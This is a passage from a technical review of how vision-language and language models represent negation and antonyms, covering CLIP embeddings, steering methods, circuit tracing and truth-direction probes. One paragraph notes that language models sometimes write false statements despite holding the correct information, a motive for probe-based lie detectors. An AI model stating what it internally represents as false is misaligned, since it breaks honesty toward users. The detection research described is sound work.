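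Quantmeyer and colleagues then ran the encoder on the affirmative caption, but replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the negated caption. If a replacement moved the score towards that of the negated caption, the activation carried information about the negation. When CLIP had answered correctly, only the activation at the word "no" had much effect in the earliest layers. At layer 4 the effect moved to the last two positions in the text, and CLIP takes the caption's embedding from the final one. Some components of layer 4 respond strongly to "no" and appear to move the information to those two positions. They responded just as strongly when CLIP answered wrongly, so its mistakes don't come from failing to detect the word.

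Adding "not" also shifts the finished embedding in the right direction. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences had an average length of 0.31, compared with 1 for a whole embedding. Their average cosine with each other was 0.62, so "not" moves different concepts in broadly the same direction. Scoring images by this difference alone ranked an image without the concept above an image with it 70% of the time. The average score was −0.017 for images with the concept and +0.008 for images without it.

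That gap of 0.025 is small compared with the effect of naming the concept. If "dog" scores 0.25 with photos of dogs and 0.18 with other photos, adding the average shifts gives "not dog" a score of 0.233 with dogs and 0.188 with everything else, so a search for "not dog" still ranks dogs first. The effect of negation would have to be about three times as large to reverse the order.

### Can a single vector mean "not a dog"?

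Kang and colleagues argue that better training could not solve the problem, because no arrangement of vectors on a sphere can represent negation correctly. They assume ideal encoders, which can place any text or image wherever it fits best. They also assume a small world of mutually exclusive objects, with one typical picture and one word for each, and no more objects than the space has dimensions. They then require that:

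- the text "not dog" is less similar to "dog" than to any other text;
- a picture of a dog is less similar to "not dog" than to any other text;
- "not dog" and "not cat" are more similar to each other than "dog" and "cat" are, because many pictures fit both negated texts.

The best vector for "not dog" is the one that maximizes the total similarity to the pictures of all the other objects, minus the similarity to the picture of a dog. The objects are spaced evenly around the origin, so all their vectors add up to zero and those of the other objects add up to −dog. The best vector therefore points along −dog − dog, which makes it the sign flip of "dog". But (−dog)·(−cat) = dog·cat, so "not dog" and "not cat" are no more similar than "dog" and "cat", which breaks the last requirement.

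Flipping the sign of the vector for "dog" still ranks images without dogs above images with dogs. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so let dog be (1, 0, 0) and cat be (0, 1, 0), for both words and pictures. The flipped dog vector, (−1, 0, 0), scores −1 with a picture of a dog and 0 with a picture of a cat. A picture of both, at about (0.71, 0.71, 0), scores −0.71. The sign flip fails only the requirement that "not dog" and "not cat" be similar, which doesn't affect image search because a search never compares two captions.

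Other vectors can also meet that demand. Let "not dog" be (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not cat" be (0, −0.6, 0.8), where the third coordinate represents negation in general. Their similarity is 0.64, compared with 0 for "dog" and "cat". A picture of a dog scores −0.6 with "not dog" and 0 with both "cat" and "not cat", so all three requirements hold. The same approach works for the evenly spaced vectors in the proof, because they always leave at least one dimension free. In their supplement, Kang and colleagues also require a picture of a cat to be more similar to "not dog" than to "dog". Both scores are 0 here, but giving every picture a small positive third coordinate breaks the tie. The proof leaves out these vectors because it covers only the vector that maximizes the total, although the requirements don't call for a maximum. It therefore rules out the sign flip as a full account of "not" without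 ruling out all other vectors.

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, reach the same conclusion by another route. They ask whether a unit vector *n* could separate pictures with cats from pictures without them, so that every cat picture scores at most β and every other picture scores at least β + δ, for some positive gap δ. Take *m* pictures without cats, all orthogonal to one another. Their vectors add up to a vector of length √*m*, so

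*m*(β + δ) ≤ √*m*, which means β + δ ≤ 1/√*m*.

β + δ can be at most 0.1 with 100 pictures and at most 0.01 with 10,000. This limit shrinks toward zero as the number of pictures grows, and Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues take this to contradict the positive gap. There is a contradiction only if β is zero or more. Flipping the sign of "cat" gives cat pictures a score of −1 and the others 0, so β = −1 and δ = 1 satisfy both conditions. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also argue that a cutoff on similarity to "a photo of a cat" can separate cat pictures from the rest. If it can, the sign flip works too, because the same cutoff with its sign reversed separates the pictures for "not a cat".

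The inequality proves that "not a cat" cannot score highly with every picture it fits. With orthogonal concepts, a picture of a beach scores 1 with "beach" but 0 with the flip of "cat", although both captions are true. The false caption "truck" also scores 0. A single vector can therefore work for finding images without cats and still do badly at choosing between captions for one image, as NegBench's multiple-choice task requires. Vectors that would do better in searches for "not a yellow coat" exist, so CLIP's failure there is a result of what it learned.

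### Steering CLIP along a negation direction

Sammani and colleagues looked in CLIP for a general negation direction, like the third coordinate in the example. They had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions. At every layer of the text encoder, they trained a probe to distinguish original from negated captions by the activation at the last position. In all three versions of CLIP they tried, the layer 4 probe was at least 99% accurate on held-out captions.

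Such a probe might only detect words such as "no", so they also tested whether the direction affects search results. For queries with a negation, they changed the activation *h* at each layer to

*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α‖*h*‖*d*

where *d* is the probe's direction with length 1 and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The best value of α was 0.13, which keeps 87% of the original activation and adds a step 13% as long as it. Larger values distorted the rest of the query's meaning and made the results worse.

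Before comparing models, Sammani and colleagues criticized the usual way of scoring them. Benchmarks such as NegBench count only one image as correct for each query. But many COCO photographs fit a caption about a kitchen with no people in it, and a model gets no credit for returning a different one that fits. Sammani and colleagues instead used Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, as a judge. They asked it whether each retrieved image matched the non-negated part of the query and, if so, whether the image contained the excluded object.

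CLIP's top result was correct for 24% of NegBench's COCO queries by the benchmark's own labels. According to the largest judge, the top result matched the scene in 47.2% of cases, and both matched the scene and left out the excluded object in 40.3%. This means about 85% of the images that matched the scene also left out the excluded object. Most of CLIP's errors on this task come from returning the wrong scene, so a model can improve its score without handling "no" any better. NegCLIP seems to have improved this way. It matched the scene in 62.0% of cases and met both conditions in 53.1%, but 86% of its matching images left out the excluded object, almost the same share as CLIP's.

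Sammani and colleagues then wrote 900 shorter queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, and used them to search 25,000 photographs. By the largest judge's scoring, steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for a version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on millions of negated captions. Two smaller judges scored the fine-tuned model one or two points higher than steering, so the methods are about equally good, although steering needed only 4,000 captions and their negated versions. In a further test of only ten queries about unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, steering raised the number of successes from six to eight.

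It is less clear why steering works. The method adds the same direction whether the query excludes a cashier or a fridge, so the direction alone does not identify the excluded object. Later layers of CLIP may combine the direction with the object's name. The direction may also favour pictures that look empty in general, which would help with many of these queries.

### Comparing the repairs

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to repair CLIP by fine-tuning it on about 70 million generated captions with negations, for a collection of roughly 10 million images. Part of the training used groups of four captions for the same image, only one of which was correct, so the model had to use the word "no" to choose correctly. Fine-tuning on the collection's original captions lowered CLIP's multiple-choice score on COCO from 39.2% to 34.7%, so the gains from the negated captions came from the negations and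 not from extra training. With ordinary queries, however, the original captions raised retrieval success from 54.8% to 58.8%, while the full set of negated captions left it at 54.2%.

SpaceVLM leaves CLIP unchanged. A language model splits a query such as "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat", and CLIP embeds each part separately as *a* and *n*. The method draws a region of similar vectors around each and looks for the middle of the part that is close to *a* but outside the region around *n*. The result is

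*q* = [sin(φ + θ/2) *a* − sin(φ − θ/2) *n*] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between *a* and *n*, and φ is the angular radius of each region. If the two parts have a cosine of 0.90 and each region includes everything with a cosine of at least 0.92 to its centre, *q* is about 1.35*a* − 0.40*n*. Its cosine with "a dog" is 0.98, but its cosine with "a cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.81. This is a form of subtraction, with a step size that depends on how similar the two parts are. It also produces a single vector, despite the authors' argument that a single vector cannot represent negation.

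Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on NegBench's multiple-choice questions:

| Model | COCO, all questions | COCO, correct caption negated | VOC2007, all questions | VOC2007, correct caption negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2% | 6.6% | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 54.2% | 33.2% | 60.1% | 31.7% |
| CLIP with SpaceVLM | 66.3% | 71.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
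| Fine-tuned CLIP with SpaceVLM | 69.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

SpaceVLM's advantage is large, and ordinary queries give the same results as before because the method isn't applied to them. But it relies on a language model to recognize "not" and decide what it applies to, which CLIP has difficulty doing. SpaceVLM also fine-tunes that language model on small parts of COCO and VOC2007, and sets the size of the regions separately for each dataset. If the regions are too large, a search for "not a photo of a mountain" returns pictures that have nothing to do with mountains, much as negating the unicorn emoji's vector led to a basketball.

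Xiao and colleagues instead add two trained modules to CLIP. In their system, CLIPGlasses, one module estimates the embedding of the negated object and the other sets how strongly to penalize it. The final score is the usual similarity minus a penalty for the image's resemblance to the negated object. The penalty's strength depends on the image as well as the text, so the score no longer comes from one fixed query vector. When Xiao and colleagues trained both CLIPGlasses and ConCLIP on 188,000 images, ConCLIP did slightly better on similar test data (99.7% against 96.6%) but worse on NegBench's COCO questions (25.7% against 34.5%). On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, ConCLIP was about three points less accurate than the original CLIP, while CLIPGlasses was less than one point below it. These scores are not comparable with those in the table. Xiao and colleagues report 10.2%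 for NegCLIP on the COCO questions, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues report 28.6%.

Kang and colleagues replace the single similarity with a grid of similarities between each word of the caption and each patch of the image, which a small network turns into a score. With a slightly different version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on the COCO questions from 41.5% to 48.6%, less than SpaceVLM achieved.

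Language models that accept images handle these questions far better than CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, clearly outperformed the CLIP models on the multiple-choice task. LLaVA uses one of CLIP's own image encoders, so the image vectors must contain enough information to tell whether an object is present. The difference lies in the text processing, because LLaVA passes the question to a language model that was trained on ordinary writing, where negation is common, and that processes the image and the words together. Such models also have biases, including a tendency to answer "yes" too often. Sammani and colleagues assume rather than measure that their judge answers simple questions reliably.

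These models are also too slow to replace CLIP in a large search. CLIP can embed a million photographs once and compare each new query with the stored vectors, whereas a model like LLaVA would have to process every photograph for every query. A search engine could use CLIP to find a few hundred candidates, then use the slower model to remove those that contain the excluded object.

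## How does a language model compute "not" and "opposite of"?

Language models handle "not" better than CLIP does, but they still make mistakes, such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines open models to find out what causes such mistakes and which steps lead to a correct answer.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to these vectors in two stages. First, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Then neurons process the vector at each position separately. The scores depend only on the final vector at the last position, so "not" can affect the prediction only if information about it reaches that vector.

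### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues used prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". To complete this prompt correctly, a model has to use "not" to change the effect of "amphibian". Adding up what each word suggests would fail, because "animal" suggests animals, "amphibian" suggests frogs, and "not" suggests no particular animal, since it can precede any concept.

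The suppression hypothesis is that the model raises the scores of all animals and then lowers the scores of amphibians. The construction hypothesis is that it builds a new vector for "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of dogs and other mammals. Earlier research on language models found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they read from, which supports suppression. Some neuroscience research supports construction in people.

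### The right shift but the wrong answer

The test set had 162 questions in four phrasings each, which makes 648 negated prompts. Each had a positive twin with a word such as "indeed" in place of "not", and each version had one designated answer, here "dog" and "frog". A model passed the negated prompt if it scored "dog" above "frog". Zhou and colleagues tested six models with about seven billion weights each:

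| Model | Positive prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Pairs that shift the right way | Negated prompts correct with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

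If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points in the positive prompt and by 1 point in the negated one, the scores have shifted the right way, but the model still answers "frog". The scores shifted the right way in 95–98% of pairs, but the models got only about half of the negated prompts right. Averaging over several acceptable answers rather than using one raised accuracy on negated prompts to only 53–64%.

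The shift is weak evidence that a model processes negation correctly. If "not" only made the model less confident, "frog" would lose part of its lead and the pair would still count. Zhou and colleagues therefore also switched off parts of each model to see whether it already contained a better answer.

### Shortcut heads

They did this with attention sinking, which lets each position, from a chosen layer onwards, take in information only from itself and from a meaningless marker at the start of the text. Attention heads tend to focus on that marker when there is nothing useful to copy. In these models, 64% to 80% of the attention at the last position already goes to these two places, so the restriction disturbs the model less than deleting the heads would.

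Sinking all the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late heads act as shortcuts that promote "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", even when "not" comes before "amphibian". Naming a concept in a prompt to exclude it therefore also promotes words associated with it, which matters for instructions that tell a model what not to do.

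Sinking removed only 18% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. These figures are the best case, because they come from the starting layer that worked best for each model on the same prompts. Shortcut heads therefore cause some of the failures, but most of the errors must have another cause or come from shortcuts that this method cannot remove.

The shortcuts seem to develop early in training. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then rose again across the copies its developers released from different stages of training. This is probably because a model learns which words go together before it learns how "not" changes them.

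### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues then traced the successful computation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models first move information about "not" to the word it negates. The researchers trained a probe to tell negated from positive prompts using only the activation at the end of Y (for example, "amphibian"). The probe was almost perfectly accurate by layer 4 of Llama's 32 layers. A single direction separated the two groups, so at this stage the representation of "not amphibian" may be little more than the vector for "amphibian" plus a "not" vector.

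Next, attention heads in the middle layers carry the result to the last position. Zhou and colleagues located these heads with path patching, which runs the model on the negated prompt but replaces the attention output of a few layers with the output from the positive prompt. If the answer changes from "dog" to "frog", those layers were carrying the negation. They also sank the attention heads in a few layers at a time. Both methods identified layers around 14 in Llama. Sinking the heads around layer 17 instead improved the answers, so the helpful heads and the shortcut heads are only a few layers apart.

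Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the middle layers contribute. This method applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens that the vector would promote or suppress. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Liquids are not gases either, so the constructed vector favours a typical alternative.

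A second language model then checked the ten most promoted tokens in each of several middle layers. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one token related to "not Y". Among the most suppressed tokens, it found words related to Y for more than 30% of prompts. In prompts about Europe, for example, the attention output suppressed "Europeans" and "europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but use construction more than suppression.

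The gap between 80% and 30% probably overstates the difference. Far more words relate to "not biodegradable" than to "biodegradable", so a match for the negated phrase is easier to find. The checking model's instructions gave "remaining" as an example of evidence for "not biodegradable", on the grounds that things that don't decompose remain. Later research on antonyms found that the logit lens can also miss information that a model uses.

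In the last step, neurons in layers 17 to 25 turn the constructed vector into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues split the neurons' output into sparse autoencoder features and looked for those that promoted the correct answer. One feature promoted "metal" and "silver" after "not gases at room temperature", and another promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. This step is the least certain because they examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for only eight.

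### When any other answer will do

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city but Madrid is correct, so the model needs no vector for "not Madrid". They wrote roughly 105,000 pairs of questions, with and without the negation, and tested eight models, including two commercial ones. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

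In Gemma 3 12B, negation changed the activation at the last position in much the same way whatever the question. At one middle layer, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean. Subtracting that mean change restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

Later layers respond to this signal in three ways. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, others strengthen the general category, and certain neurons promote a particular member of that category, such as Paris when the original answer was Madrid. These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, rather than selecting for ones that differ from it. This causes errors when the usual substitute is the answer the question rules out. Gemma changed its answer only 34% of the time in such cases, compared with 53% when its usual substitute was a different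 answer.

Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do, possibly because their questions differ. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, so the model has something to construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" only rules out one city.

They also explain failures differently, arguing that the model's correction is often too weak even without interference from shortcuts. One important head reduced the share of its attention on words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. The models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This could explain many of the errors that remained after Zhou and colleagues switched off the late heads.

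If the correction is too weak, strengthening it should help. Yoon and colleagues calculated new target scores with the formula

target = original + β(negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the model's scores for the two versions of a question and β is at least 1. In the frog example, negation reduced the lead of "frog" from 5 points to 1, a shift of 4. With β = 1.5 the shift is 6, so "frog" ends up 1 point behind. They chose β separately for each question, with a larger margin where the model had been more confident, and trained Gemma to match the targets. It then changed its answer in 97% of cases instead of 58%, and in 85% instead of 47% on kinds of questions it had not trained on. Its scores on general tests barely changed.

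Ordinary training on examples of acceptable answers changed the answer just as effectively, but the model then gave the most common substitute in each category about 92% of the time.

### "Opposite of" as an instruction

Unlike "not hot", "the opposite of hot" usually has one best answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a single vector can make a model produce opposites. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lists of words and their antonyms, followed by a new word to complete. They then shuffled the antonyms so that the model could no longer infer the task, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average on the correct lists. Ten heads did the most to restore the right answers across a range of tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on the correct antonym lists is the antonym function vector.

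Adding this vector to GPT-J's activations at layer 9 made the model produce antonyms in ordinary sentences that contained no examples. After 'The word "x", means', where x is a real word, the model gave the word's antonym 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. With the vector, it gave the antonym 53% of the time even when the sentence asked for a synonym. These figures cover only words whose antonym GPT-J could give after seeing ten examples.

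Todd and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to word embeddings could not turn each word into its opposite, since a vector that turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot" would have to be zero. This argument does not rule out reflection, because reflecting a vector twice returns it to where it started. The function vector avoids the problem with addition by triggering computation in later layers, which can treat "hot" and "cold" differently. Its effect falls sharply when it is added in the last layers, where little computation is left.

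In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) retested function vectors for antonyms and 11 other tasks on six newer models with seven to nine billion weights. A vector made with one phrasing, such as "The opposite of X is", worked almost as well with another, such as "antonym(X) =". Applying the logit lens to the vectors gave incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time. This fits the idea that the vectors carry instructions rather than answers.

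In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer. A small neural network trained to read the activations found the answer in five of these cases. The logit lens could similarly miss some of the suppression that Zhou and colleagues used it to look for.

A model may also have more than one antonym vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson compared the heads that drive a model's answers with those that represent a concept the same way however the prompt presents it. The two sets were in similar layers but consisted of different heads, so a vector that reliably identifies antonyms does not necessarily make the model produce them.

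### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, computes an antonym. They used prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They traced the steps in a substitute model that had 30 million interpretable features in place of Claude's neurons, then tested their conclusions by changing activations in Claude itself.

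In all three languages, the model combined an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. Most of the features involved were active in all three prompts. Features for smallness and for antonyms together activated features for largeness, and other features selected the right language for the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, Claude gave the word for "cold" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These substitutions would not work if the mechanism could only turn "small" into "large".

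However, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the synonym features at six times their normal strength for the intervention to work, which may move the activations outside their normal distribution. Their method also gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it could not explain how the antonym features turned smallness into largeness.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of that gap. In the French prompt, a small group of attention heads changes small to large. Features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt and features that mark "petit" as an adjective direct these heads to "petit". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, Claude stopped predicting "grand" and instead predicted "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". This is most likely because the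 prompt was already about smallness, and the operation that would have changed it to largeness was gone.

### Does any of this amount to a sign flip?

Yoon and colleagues found that negation leaves information about the category largely intact, which does not fit a sign flip of the whole activation. Zhou and colleagues' account does not fit a sign flip either, because "not" first appears as an added direction, which later layers combine with the concept. The same "not" leads to "solid" in one prompt and "inland" in another, and no single step or reflection explains both.

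The synonym and antonym operations are not opposite vectors either, although asking for a synonym is in one sense the reverse of asking for an antonym. Lindsey and colleagues found that the vectors that features use to detect the two requests all have positive inner products with one another. Among the vectors those features add to the model's activations, the lowest inner product was only slightly negative.

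The heads that produce antonyms may still reverse part of a word's vector. The forum post *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* tested 13 models with up to three billion weights on 54 pairs of opposites, and found heads that map words to their antonyms in 11 of the models. The best head in Pythia-1b gave the right antonym for just over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud".

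Each head multiplies the vectors it reads by a matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales vectors in that direction. In the antonym heads, the eigenvalues of largest magnitude were mostly negative and close to −1, so the heads seem to reverse vectors along some directions without changing their length. The remaining directions may carry what a word and its antonym share. In the two-dimensional example, a head that kept the first coordinate and flipped the sign of the second would turn hot, (10, 3), into cold, (10, −3).

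This would be reflection along selected directions, which avoids the main fault of the full sign flip. But the evidence is incomplete. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions was inconclusive, partly because the heads also convert vectors from the model's form for input words to its form for output words. A negative eigenvalue is harder to interpret when the input and output use different coordinates.

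### Do larger models work the same way?

Small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. Diera and Scherp added features associated with antonyms to activations for unrelated word pairs. This raised the share of pairs that a probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points in Llama 3.1, but by only 16 in Pythia-70M and 3 in GPT-2, which are both far smaller. In the forum post, the two models without clear antonym heads were the smallest Pythia models, and the largest models in two families seemed to spread the task over several heads. Anthropic reports that larger models share more circuitry between languages.

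Zhou and colleagues traced the steps of negation in only two models, neither of which had been further trained as a chatbot. They studied explicit words such as "not" and "cannot", leaving out "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". They had the models complete prompts, so they also didn't test whether a model represents a negated statement as true.

Yoon and colleagues tested chatbots and found that increasing model size reduces the problem but does not remove it. The versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights repeated the original answer in 61%, 53% and 37% of cases. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 52% and 40%. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of commercial models, so they cannot tell from these figures whether the cause is the same as in Gemma.

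The questions are also strange, since people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain. A chatbot that answers "Madrid" may be treating "not" as a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but did not require them to sound natural, so the failure rates probably overstate how often such models misread "not" in normal use. Zhou and colleagues used more natural prompts, but looked only at the scores for the next token. A model that writes out its reasoning first could name the excluded answer and then check its reply against it.

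## How does negation change the way a model represents truth?

Language models sometimes write false statements even when their activations contain the correct information. Some researchers hope to catch this with a lie detector, a probe that uses the activations to predict whether a statement is true. They usually train the probe on simple statements, some true ("The city of Paris is in France") and some false ("The city of Paris is in Australia"). Adding "not" to every statement swaps which ones are true. Early probes often failed on the negated statements, and some got nearly all of them wrong.

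A likely reason is that a probe can do well on affirmative statements just by detecting that names like "Paris" and "France" belong together. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same pair of names, so such a probe would mark it as true.

### Cities and negated cities

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for affirmative statements about which country a city is in and for the same statements with "not". In the early layers, the direction from false to true for the affirmative statements was opposite to the direction for the negated ones. The two directions were at right angles a few layers later and eventually lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain both a truth feature and a feature for close association, such as that between Paris and France. Association goes with truth in affirmative statements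 but with falsehood in negated ones, so the directions would be opposite where the association feature is stronger and line up where the truth feature is stronger.

Another test was whether "truth" was just a measure of how probable the text was. In the largest Llama 2 model, a statement's probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 in the affirmative dataset but at −0.63 in the negated one. The correlation is negative there because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth conflict, so the truth probes must have picked up something more.

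Adding a truth direction to a model's activations changed its output more when the direction was trained on both affirmative and negated statements than on affirmative statements alone. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, then measured how far the model's true-or-false output moved towards its output for true statements, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). The direction computed as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements scored 0.77 when it came from affirmative statements alone and 0.85 when negated statements were included. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.81.

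Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and another when they are negated. Both directions lie in a two-dimensional plane, which also contains a direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The statements covered cities and several other topics, and the same pattern appeared in models from the Llama and Gemma families.

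### The two-by-two design

To find these directions, researchers write each fact in four forms: affirmative and true (AT), affirmative and false (AF), negated and true (NT), and negated and false (NF). They average the activations for each form and define

*t*_A = AT − AF, *t*_N = NT − NF

*t*_G = (*t*_A + *t*_N)/2, *t*_P = (*t*_A − *t*_N)/2

The truth direction is *t*_A for affirmative statements and *t*_N for negated statements. Their average, *t*_G, is the general truth direction, and *t*_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

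Suppose activations have two coordinates. We subtract the average affirmative activation from each affirmative statement's activation, and do the same for the negated statements. If the four forms then lie at the points in the table, the directions are *t*_A = (4, 6), *t*_N = (4, −6), *t*_G = (4, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 6). Each score is the dot product of the statement's activation with the direction, and a positive score means "true".

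| Statement | Activation | Score along *t*_A | Score along *t*_G | Score along *t*_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 | −18 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 | −18 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 | 18 |

The probe along *t*_A classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, while the one along *t*_G classifies all four correctly. Scores along *t*_P are positive for both statements about France and negative for both about Australia, so this direction tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". It does not separate affirmative from negated statements, although some papers call it the polarity direction.

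The definitions also show when a probe will reverse. Multiplying out gives

*t*_A · *t*_N = ‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖²

which is 16 − 36 = −20 in the example. If *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, a probe trained on affirmative statements scores negated ones backwards. If the two have equal length, it can only guess, and if *t*_G is longer, it gets them right. These cases match the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in successive layers.

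Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change in a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and 32 layers. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements but near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, *t*_G explained more than *t*_P, and the probes began to work on negated statements too.

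Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane is a temporary stage in the model's processing. They describe the early probes as mainly detecting sentence polarity, but the probes more likely detect whether the city and country belong together, because polarity alone cannot distinguish a true affirmative statement from a false one. It makes sense for this to come first, since a model has to retrieve where Paris is before it can apply "not" to the answer.

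The choice of layer may also explain some failures that researchers have attributed to weak models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in the smallest Llama 2 model, four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and all six in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested the 8-billion-parameter model at about layer 12, where *t*_P and *t*_G are equally strong, and the probes might have done better a few layers later.

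### Three directions in Llama 2

The two-by-two design allows a third direction, which separates affirmative from negated statements. The table doesn't show it because we subtracted each group's average separately. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked for all three directions in the smallest Llama 2 model. For each city, they calculated the directions along which the four forms of the statement differed most. This calculation requires knowing which statements belong together, but not which are true.

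The strongest direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, which is the role of *t*_P in the table. The third separated affirmative from negated statements. The method always returns perpendicular directions, so the right angles between these three are a weak finding. It is more informative that each direction matched one simple property, because the method could have returned mixtures of them. The averages of the four forms can differ in at most three independent ways, so these directions account for all the differences between them.

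A separate truth direction matters because a probe cannot get the truth of a statement by adding up its polarity and the truth of the claim without "not". Let *b* be +1 if that claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let *p* be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The statement is true when *b* × *p* = 1. A linear probe that uses only *b* and *p* gives a score of *xb* + *yp* + *z*. The scores of the two true forms, *x* + *y* + *z* and −*x* − *y* + *z*, add up to 2*z*, and so do the scores of the two false forms, *x* − *y* + *z* and −*x* + *y* + *z*. No choice of *x*, *y* and *z* can therefore score both true forms above both false ones. If a linear probe on the network's representations classifies all four forms correctly, the network must already have computed something equivalent to *b* × *p*.

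The direction *t*_G may not be a basic feature that the model uses. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader suggested that *t*_G might be a mixture of several narrower features, in which case a probe could fail on unfamiliar text, such as statements in French. Bürger agreed that the experiments could not rule this out, but noted that the direction had worked on new topics and new kinds of statement.

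### A small model where the unnegated claim dominates

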